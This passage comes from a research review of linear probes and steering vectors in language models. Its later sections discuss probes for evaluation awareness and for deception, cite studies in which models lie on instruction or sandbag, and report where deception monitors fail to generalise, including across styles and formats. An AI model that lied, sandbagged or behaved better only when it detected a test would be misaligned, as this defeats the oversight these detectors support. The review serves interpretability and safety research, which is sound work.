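Steering tended to work well or badly on the same datasets in both Llama and Qwen. The rank correlation of average steerability between the two models was 0.77, and 0.59 when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Correlations were also high with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. Failures of steering, like its successes, may therefore recur across model families.

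### Predicting failure from the training examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vectors. Braun tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all test inputs in the wrong direction, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

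Two properties of the training examples predicted which datasets steering would fail on. The first is directional agreement. Each question gives a difference vector, dᵢ, between the matching and non-matching answers, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between dᵢ and v. For example, the differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) average to (1, 0), with an agreement of 0.89. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same steering vector, but their agreement is only 0.32 because both point well away from it.

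The second property is how well the two groups of activations separate along v. Braun measured this by

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the groups' average projections on v, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. Datasets with high agreement or a high d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

High agreement does not guarantee reliable steering, however. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The instructions and examples raised agreement, but no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others. Repeating the same instruction in every prompt may make the differences more alike without making them represent the behaviour better.

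Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues raise another possibility, that one dataset may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. Braun's logistic regression separated the two groups of activations almost completely, even in a dataset that steered badly. This is little evidence that the behaviour was still linearly decodable, because Braun fitted and evaluated the classifier on the same activations.

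### Why a concept can be easy to read and hard to steer

A probe works as long as activations differ consistently with and without the concept. Steering also depends on how later layers process the changed activations, which can vary between prompts.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the first is 1 when a behaviour is present and 0 when it isn't. A probe on the first number has an AUROC of 1. Suppose also that the training examples of the behaviour are more formal, which raises the second number, so that the difference of means is (1, 1). If the later layers respond differently to formality in two kinds of prompt, adding this vector has opposite effects:

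| Kind of prompt | Score for the matching answer | Change after adding (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | h₁ + 2h₂ | +3 |
| Second | h₁ − 2h₂ | −1 |

If both kinds are equally common, the average change is +1, so steering appears to work even though it moves half the inputs the wrong way. Adding (1, 0) would raise every score by 1. But even that direction would have no effect if the later layers did not use the first number.

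Real models show similar problems. Khan and colleagues had to remove a neutral component from an emotion direction in Qwen2.5 before it steered well, and a truth direction in Gemma 3 had the opposite effect after one conversation. The 1,036-concept study does not rule out this unreliability, because it averages steering scores over many prompts. Linear probes can thus detect a concept in every family tested while steering remains unreliable in each. To show that steering transfers to a new model, a study should report both the average effect and how many individual inputs it shifts the output for in the intended direction.

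## The layer at which concepts are easiest to read

A probe reads one layer, so anyone looking for a known concept in a new model has to decide which layer to try. Researchers report the layer as a relative depth, since models differ in their number of layers. To find the best layer, they usually train a separate probe on every layer and pick the layer whose probe scores highest on held-out examples.

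### When the peak is arbitrary

This procedure works badly when many layers are about equally good. Take a 32-layer model and test its probes on two sets of 100 examples:

| Layer | True accuracy | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 16 | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| 20 | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| 24 | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| 28 | 74% | 73% | 75% |

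Accuracy peaks at layer 20 (a relative depth of 0.63) on the first set and at layer 12 (0.38) on the second. With 100 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the difference is only noise. The highest scores also overstate accuracy, because the top-scoring layer has usually benefited from chance as well as being accurate. Layer 20 has the highest score on the first set, 84%, but its true accuracy is 81%.

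Choosing the layer on a separate validation set removes the inflation. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer on 10% of its questions and reports that layer's accuracy on another 20%. The location of the peak is still just as uncertain, so it also helps to report a range. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports the unbroken run of layers that reach at least 95% of the best score, and the earliest layer within one standard error of that score. In the toy case, the 95% range is layers 12–24 on both test sets.

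### How often the peak is in the middle

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) probed three chat models at every layer. The models read true and false answers or claims from four datasets, and the probes used the activation at the last token. Each cell gives the best linear probe's AUROC and the relative depth of its layer.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
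|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.914 at 0.41 | 0.904 at 0.50 | 0.915 at 0.68 |
| HaluEval (answers with a source text) | 0.998 at 0.47 | 0.998 at 0.56 | 0.997 at 0.68 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 at 0.53 | 0.960 at 0.44 | 0.921 at 0.71 |
| Synthetic (capitals, elements, books, planets) | 1.00 at 1.00 | 0.998 at 0.56 | 1.00 at 0.61 |

Aiersilan reports that probes, including those with hidden layers, peak at 40–90% of depth. Llama's peak at the last layer on the synthetic set is arbitrary, since several late layers score about 1.00. That set's 400 items also come from only 78 facts, so most of the test facts probably appeared in the probes' training data. On the other datasets, Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. The best scores are slightly inflated because Aiersilan used the same test scores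 to choose the layers and report the results, on test sets of about 80 items.

Results on other tasks are similar. Huq and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contradicts itself. They tested 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, and in most of them the best layer was near the middle. The best probes reached 91% accuracy, while a classifier given only word frequencies reached 36%, barely better than guessing (33%), so the documents' vocabulary can't explain the probes' accuracy.

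The middle layers are only a rough guide to where a concept is easiest to read. Readability peaked there in most of the transformer and state-space models that Hoang and colleagues tested, but valence peaked in early layers of Gemma 4, and the truth of sums became readable only in late layers of Llama 3.1. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) compared knowledge of mythology across 18 open models and found that it was easiest to read in early layers of Gemma, middle layers of Yi and late layers of Qwen 7B.

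Some features are easiest to read well before the middle of the model. Rahul and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B recorded speech as input. The model has no separate audio encoder, so its 48 language-model layers do nearly all the processing. Linear probes read pitch best at layer 4 and speech sounds best at layer 11. By layer 24, the F1 score for speech sounds had dropped from 0.65 to 0.13 (1 is perfect).

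### Easy and hard concepts

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models represent simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They probed nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families on nine datasets. The table gives accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the coin-flip questions are about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

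| Dataset | First layer | 25% of depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, true or false | 48% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| IMDb reviews, sentiment | 73% | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| CounterFact, true or false | 49% | 76% | 81% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| StrategyQA | 57% | 68% | 76% | 72% | 71% | 69% |
| Coin flips | 48% | 53% | 83% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Scores on the easy tasks level off by a quarter of the way through the model, so they have no meaningful peak. Of the six depths shown, sentiment scores highest at the last layer, but only 0.1 points higher than at the middle one. Scores on the harder tasks do peak, and the coin-flip score falls 18 points from the middle layer to the last.

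Jin and colleagues summarise each curve with two points. The jumping point is the first relative depth at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer. The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but their formula uses the last depth at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. On a flat curve, that would be the end of the network, so the reported converging points are hard to interpret without the curves.

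One of their examples of early understanding also looks like an artefact. On CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, the probe on Llama 2 13B scored 74% at the first layer and not much higher at any later one. But its F1 score at the first layer was 0.03, which means it got 74% by nearly always predicting the more common class.

Within a family, larger models generally reached higher peak accuracy, and their accuracy levelled off at a smaller relative depth. For coin flips, however, accuracy levelled off later in larger Qwen models, and the pattern for IMDb was irregular.

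### Why not the final layer?

The softmax-based proofs of linear structure cover only the final layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, offer a partial explanation. They used activations from every layer of several models as features for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2–16% on average. To find out what sets these layers apart, they measured how widely the activations spread out. With the activations of a text's tokens as the rows of a matrix Z, and λ₁, λ₂, … as the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, they compute

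S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

The quantity e^S is roughly the number of directions in use. For four tokens with perpendicular activations of equal length, each pᵢ is ¼ and e^S is 4. If all four activations were identical, e^S would be 1.

In Pythia, S dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models. Skean and colleagues think these layers remove detail while keeping the content, and that the last layers then specialise in predicting the next token. They attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. Four vision models trained in other ways became steadily more accurate up to the last layer, while AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had both the dip in S and a peak in accuracy in its middle layers.

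Two other studies fit this account. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes are worst at identifying the current token around mid-depth, as expected if the middle layers discard detail. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed Pythia 1.4B through training and found that the best layer's lead over the final layer grew at every checkpoint, reaching 0.317.

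But compression can't be the whole explanation, because S is much flatter in Mamba, whose intermediate layers also outperform its last one. Compression doesn't explain why the information takes a linear form either, and Lee and colleagues still list that as an open problem.

The theory and the experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The proofs concern whatever determines the next word, which need not include the concept a researcher is probing for. The word after "The city of Paris is in France." hardly depends on whether the statement is true, so keeping that information in the final layer would do little to help the model predict it. Even when a prompt asks for a judgement, the final layer would likely hold the model's own answer, right or wrong. The coin-flip prompts end by asking for "Yes" or "No", and three newer chat models got only 59% of them right on average. A fairer test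 of the theory would probe the final layer for the word the model is about to write rather than for a fact.

### A direction for "this is a test"

Researchers disagree about whether a model's size affects how strongly and at what depth it represents the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones. This distinction matters for AI safety because a model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart might behave better when tested.

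Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, and Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used nearly the same method. They computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer from 203 pairs of prompts, including direct questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. They then projected the activations for 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, onto that direction and averaged over the tokens.

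Chaudhary and colleagues scored each of 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families by how far its best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. They report that this score follows a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies the score by the same factor. The best layers were mostly in the early to middle part of the network.

The evidence for a smooth law within families is thin. The paper names only ten models in the four families, and only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. The scoring also slightly favours large models because it takes the best score from any layer, and more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck. A 70B Llama model has 80 layers, while an 8B one has 32. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out because its results were anomalous, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions. Qwen's scores didn't rise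 with size, and its best layers were often late ones.

Manek tested 11 models, including Qwen. The last column shows how often the model itself was right when asked whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
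| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

AUROC doesn't rise steadily with size in any of the three families, and in Gemma 2 it falls. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, no model's continuation resembled the real ending much, and Qwen's were no closer than the others', which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. These results don't refute the trend in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, which Manek did not test, but they show that it isn't general, because it fails in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

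Manek's more striking result is that the peak moves from the last layers of the small Qwen models to the first layers of the large ones. Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on surface cues that take many layers to become separable, while large models represent the context more abstractly and make it available early. But the early peak in the large models seems more likely to reflect surface cues. Manek counts layers from 1 and takes activations before each layer, so a depth of 0.021 in the 48-layer Qwen model would be the input to the first layer. At that point the activations are plain token vectors, and averaging them over a prompt records only which words it contains. Even if the count is off by one, only one layer has processed the context. A classifier based on word frequencies, like the one Huq and colleagues used, would show how well vocabulary alone separates these prompts.

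The peaks are also uncertain. On 400 prompts, the AUROC of a probe with no signal has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best AUROC among several dozen layers in Gemma 2 27B, 0.586, is not far above what chance could produce. That layer's depth of 0.304 is therefore weak evidence of a shift. Manek picks the layer with the highest AUROC, while Chaudhary and colleagues pick the one whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the prompts well with the sign reversed, but only Chaudhary and colleagues' measure would count it. Manek derives the direction from answer tokens and then applies it to whole prompts, so its sign has no fixed meaning.

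Still, the early peak in Qwen 2.5 32B appeared in both studies, and Chaudhary and colleagues found another at layer 3 of Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.2 showed no such shift, but Manek tested it only at 1B and 3B. These results all come from one set of 400 prompts. Huq and colleagues used a task that can't be solved from vocabulary and found peaks near the middle in both large and small models, so the shift may be specific to the probe and prompts used in the other studies.

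### Choosing a layer without training probes

Training a probe on every layer requires labels and computing time. In November 2026, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, proposed a way to choose a layer without either labels or probes. Their method estimates which words an activation is making the model more likely to write. For each layer l, they calculate how small changes in its activations affect the final layer, and average the results into a matrix J. For an activation a, the estimated word probabilities are

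q = softmax(UJa),

where U is the model's output matrix (normalisation left aside). The "loudness" of a concept is the log of the total probability that q gives to a list of related words. If words such as "left" and "up" have a combined probability of 0.10 at one layer and 0.01 at another, the loudness of direction is −2.3 at the first and −4.6 at the second. The method picks the layer with the highest average.

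Dimofte and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the models worked out how to cross a grid. They used linear probes to predict which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer immediately. In GPT-OSS, the probes were 80.0% accurate at the loudest layer, 15, and 81.8% accurate at the best layer, 17. In Qwen, layer 27 was the loudest and tied for the most accurate, though the researchers computed loudness at only nine layers. Accuracy in GPT-OSS barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so picking the middle layer would have worked about as well.

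Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. In GPT-OSS, probes were 12–16 points more accurate on the loudest tokens than on random ones, at every layer tested. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed direction words and the two tokens on either side of each. The test failed for a second concept, the layout of the grid, because linear probes could hardly decode it from any set of tokens. The method also needs a list of words that express the concept, which is easy to write for directions of movement but much harder for the truth of a statement.

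## Whether larger models are easier to read

Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated more cleanly in larger Llama 2 models, which suggests that larger models might be easier to read in general. "Easier to read" could mean that probes score higher on held-out examples, that they transfer better to other kinds of data, or that the models represent concepts more linearly, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Larger models also encode more facts, which can raise a probe's score even if the form of the representation doesn't change.

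### Separating random labels

None of the three claims can rest on how well a probe fits its own training examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can reproduce random yes-or-no labels perfectly. For N examples whose activations have d numbers each, the chance is

P = [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)] / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane. It equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

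For four points in a plane, the chance of at most two heads in three tosses is 7/8, so a straight line can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. Linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello model failed because of this pattern.

Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers. If 1,200 examples are labeled at random, the chance that a linear function separates the labels is the chance that 1,199 fair coin tosses give at most 768 heads. The average is 599.5 heads, with a standard deviation of 17.3, so 768 is almost ten standard deviations above the average. The chance that no linear function separates the labels is less than 1 in 10²². In the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models, activations have 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, so separation is certain, because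 1,199 tosses can't give more than 4,096 heads.

A perfect fit to 1,200 training examples is therefore not evidence that any of these models represents a concept. Training accuracy can even produce a false trend with model size. A linear function can almost never separate 5,000 randomly labeled examples in GPT-2 small but almost always can in Llama 2 7B, only because the larger model has wider activations.

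Testing on held-out examples removes this problem. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used the difference of means to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, typically fitting it to 1,600 sentences and testing it on others. As a further check, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. They based that margin on a test at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect and the differences ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points.

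By this standard, probes succeeded on 13.4% of datasets in Pythia 14M, the smallest of the 25 models, and on 94.0% in Qwen3 14B. The two models also differ in family and training data, so size may not account for the whole gap.

### Accuracy on held-out examples

The most direct evidence of a trend comes from probes that detect when a model produces output it internally represents as wrong. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size, or about 13% over the whole range. The correlation was 0.81, so size left about a third of the variation between models unexplained.

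Some of that variation may come from the choice of layer. Nordby and colleagues found that the direction for deception rotates gradually from layer to layer, and that the best layer to probe differs between models and tasks. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 78% on one kind of deception. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the single-layer probe must have scored 0.56 or less. So a low score at one layer is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

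Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, covered more models: 31, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each model they kept only trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and then used other prompts to make it answer honestly or lie. They compared four detectors:

- **Apollo probe:** reads activations while the model answers. The design comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.
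- **Did-You-Lie probe:** reads the activation where the model replies yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied.
- **Unrelated questions:** uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
- **Judge:** a separate model that reads the first model's written reasoning and its answer.

The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing gives 0.5. For all four detectors, this score tended to be higher for models that did better on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

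Capability is not the same as size, as a selection of the models shows:

| Model | Capability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 (about 1 trillion) | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

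Both probes scored higher on Qwen3.5 4B than on either Qwen3 32B or Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study. Moving from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 at 4B raised the Apollo probe's score by 0.25, while moving from 4B to 32B within Qwen3 raised it by 0.10. A new generation can therefore change a probe's score more than a larger size does, but the direction can differ between probes. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe's score rose and the Did-You-Lie probe's fell.

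These results apply to lies that a prompt asks for. Activation probes did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to lie.

For other concepts, the trend is weaker or absent. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed six models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters for specific mathematical misconceptions. The F1 score was 0.371 in the smallest model, 0.330 in the 7.6B model and 0.389 in the largest. Probes for whether an answer was correct improved with size, from 0.575 to 0.706, although the score fell twice within that range of models. The three largest models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have lowered their scores. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported a power law that also did not appear in Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2.

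Some concepts are too easy to detect to show a trend with model size. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 in Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, which leaves almost no room for improvement. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trained much smaller models than these to imitate a larger one. Even with activations of only 128 numbers, linear probes could tell whether a text was in French, contained code or concerned sports, law or medicine. Accuracy on six such concepts differed from the original model's by an average of 1.3 points.

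Readability can also rise with model size and then level off. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gave Pythia models a list of pairs, each linking a name to a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. It used a linear probe at a middle layer to identify the right task from the six listed, so chance accuracy was 0.17. By the end of training, probe accuracy was at or barely above chance in the 160M and 410M models, but was 0.65–0.71 in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models.

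Pythia's activations double in width between the 410M and 1B models, from 1,024 numbers to 2,048, so the jump may have as much to do with width as with parameter count. The width doubles again by 6.9B, but that model's probe did about as well as the others. The accuracy of the models' own answers had also levelled off, with the fully trained 1.4B and 6.9B models both right about 32% of the time in a related set of trials.

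Held-out accuracy tends to rise with model size when small models represent a concept poorly, but the trend is too irregular to predict how readable a particular concept will be in the next model.

### Transfer to other kinds of data

Transfer to other datasets can stay poor while held-out accuracy improves. An independent researcher reran Apollo Research's tests on five Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The tests covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Across 30 combinations of model, training dataset and different test dataset, AUROC averaged 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. The table shows the three Llama models.

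| Model | Trained and tested on role-play | Trained on role-play, tested on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |

The probes ranked honest replies as more deceptive than sandbagging ones, most consistently in the largest of the three models. Reversing their scores would give a useful detector, but knowing to reverse them requires labelled examples of sandbagging, which could be used to train a new probe instead.

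It's not clear that deception itself causes the reversal. The role-play examples were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have relied on format. A probe trained on sandbagging reached at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples even in the 1B model, so those examples may have been too easy to tell apart. A 70B Llama model wrote all the replies, so the smaller models were reading deceptive text rather than producing it.

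In one study, deception probes seemed to transfer less well in larger models. Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 chat models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. On eight unusual styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to 0.485 in the 27B model.

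The cause was the training data. When Kumar trained new probes on the neutral material plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four, AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The larger model already contained the information, but training a probe on one style had not produced a direction that worked for the rest.

Cover's formula suggests one reason this might happen more in a larger model. The 27B model's activations are about twice as wide as the 4B model's, so more directions fit the same training examples perfectly, and many of them will depend on incidental features such as tone. Varied examples rule out more of those directions. Kumar did not test this explanation, and retrained probes with extra styles at only two model sizes.

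Probes also handle a change in style more easily than a change in the kind of deception. When Kumar moved probes between datasets, a gap of 0.336 remained in the 12B model and 0.425 in the 27B model after allowing for differences in the best layer. All three main datasets used prompts to induce deception, so the probes may partly have detected the instructions.

Training probes on varied data helps more in some models than in others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using either TruthfulQA alone or three datasets together, and tested them on a dataset not used in training. For science and commonsense questions, training on three datasets rather than one raised AUROC by 31 and 28 points in Qwen2 7B, and by 42 and 33 points in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 models the gain was at most 5.2 points. The GPT-2 models are smaller, but they are also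 older and lack assistant training, so the paper makes no claim about size.

Truth probes give more support to the idea that transfer improves with size. Bao and colleagues found that these probes transferred better to negated statements in more capable Llama models. *Latent Fact-Checking* (Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters on claims from fact-checking organisations. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy when the researchers applied a direction from one dataset to another. Each test set had only 100 claims, though, so small differences between models mean little.

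Most of the evidence that probes transfer better in larger models comes from truth probes applied to related material. For deception, the variety of the training data has mattered far more than model size, and there is no good evidence that size alone makes a probe for one kind of deception work on another.

### More linear, or better informed?

Suppose a linear probe on a model's activations perfectly separates true statements from false ones for facts the model has learned, and performs at chance for the rest. If the model has learned 40% of the facts, the probe will be right on those and on half of the remaining 60%, for an accuracy of 70%. For a larger model that has learned 80% of the facts, accuracy will be 90%, a gain of 20 points, even though the learned facts are represented just as linearly in both models.

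Cooney and colleagues tested each model only on facts it knows, which is one way to separate the two explanations. Their trend therefore can't come simply from larger models knowing more trivia. It could still come from other differences in ability. For example, a weak model may fail to lie when told to, which would mislabel some of its test examples. The scores also don't isolate linear structure, because the search for the best version of each activation probe included small nonlinear networks.

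The other two detectors also did better on more capable models, although neither uses a direction in the activations. One used answer probabilities, and the other was a judge that read text. The judge had an extra advantage with newer models because many of them write out their reasoning. At least part of the trend, then, seems to be that more capable models lie in ways that are easier to detect by any method.

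Larger models are also better at recognising lies when asked directly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models, without using probes, whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. The smaller models did little better than chance, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording, and Qwen3 235B reached 0.98–0.99. If a model can work out that a reply is a lie, a probe may detect that conclusion, and the probe would then improve with model size for the same reason the answers do.

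Comparing linear and nonlinear probes tests more directly whether larger models store concepts more linearly. If small models stored a concept nonlinearly and large models stored it linearly, a nonlinear probe should do much better than a linear one in small models, and its advantage should shrink as models grow. Gurnee and Tegmark's results on place and date don't show this pattern. For release dates, the gap in R² between the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models was about five times the largest gain from a nonlinear probe in any model. The larger model seems to store dates more accurately rather than more linearly.

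*PoolBench* (2026) made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, on concepts ranging from register to syntax. Where the linear probe was near chance, the nonlinear one was too, so in models of this size a nonlinear probe usually can't find a concept that a linear probe misses. A more powerful probe with more training data might still find it. The models are too close in size to show a trend.

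Kumar also found no difference between linear and nonlinear probes in Gemma 3, but both scored almost 1 at every size, so the comparison could hardly have shown one. A separate test used only the first principal component of the activations. Its AUROC was 0.609 at 1B, 0.661 at 4B, 0.804 at 12B and 0.672 at 27B, with no steady trend. Kumar concludes that a single direction is insufficient for deception. That conclusion is too strong for the main dataset, where the ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction and was almost perfect. The low scores show only that deception is not the largest source of variation in the activations.

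The most informative experiment asks about something much simpler, the letters in a word. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, studied 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to separate what a model stores about a word from what it produces in response to a question. They therefore trained probes to identify a word's last letter, among other properties, from two places:

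1. The word's own tokens, in a sentence that merely says the word "cat" appears in it. These tokens come before anything that could hint at a task.
2. The end of a prompt that asks for the last letter, where the model is about to answer.

They tested the probes on words missing from the training data. To account for shortcuts, they subtracted the accuracy of the best predictor that used only superficial properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

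| Where the probe reads the last letter | Qwen3 0.6B | Phi-4 14B | Correlation with log size, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word's own tokens, no question | 0.307 | 0.344 | 0.47 |
| End of the question | 0.257 | 0.434 | 0.73 |

The correlation in the first row is not statistically significant (p = 0.066), and the correlations for two other properties, the first letter and the most frequent letter, were slightly negative. So larger models don't reliably store a word's letters in a more readable form. About 70% of the stored information was already in the token vectors before the first layer.

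Information increases with model size only at the end of the question, and only in the second half of the network. In the first quarter, probes there for the word's last letter averaged 75% accuracy regardless of model size, perhaps because attention copies the spelling from the adjacent word. In the later layers, accuracy rose again, much more so in larger models. In the smallest model, a probe recovered less information at the end of the question than in the word itself, while in Phi-4 it recovered more.

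Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late growth comes from computing the answer, combining information across the word's tokens, or putting existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. The last would be a real gain in linearity, but it would depend on the question. Their result also means that comparing models can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which token the probe reads. Probing only the end of a question would suggest that larger models represent spelling better, even though probing the words themselves shows no reliable improvement.

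No one has proven that representations become more linear as models grow. For place, date and spelling, the evidence better fits the explanation that larger models know more and do more processing on a question. To settle this for truth or deception, researchers would need to test several sizes of model from one family on facts that all of them know, using linear and nonlinear probes that both score well below 1.

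## Whether a direction can be carried from one model to another

The comparisons between models so far use probes that researchers trained separately in each model. A stronger test of whether two models share any structure is to take the vector found in one and use it in the other.

Copying the numbers across fails, because models often differ in width (2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B) and their coordinates are arbitrary. In the toy case below, model B has exactly the same structure as model A, turned by 90 degrees:

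| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First statement, false | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| First statement, true | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Second statement, false | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Second statement, true | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Neutral text | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Another neutral text | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |

The distance between any two texts is the same in both models. But the truth direction is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so their cosine similarity is 0. Using A's vector in B gives an AUROC of 0.5.

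### Fitting a map

To connect the two models, a researcher runs the same texts through both and fits a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b,

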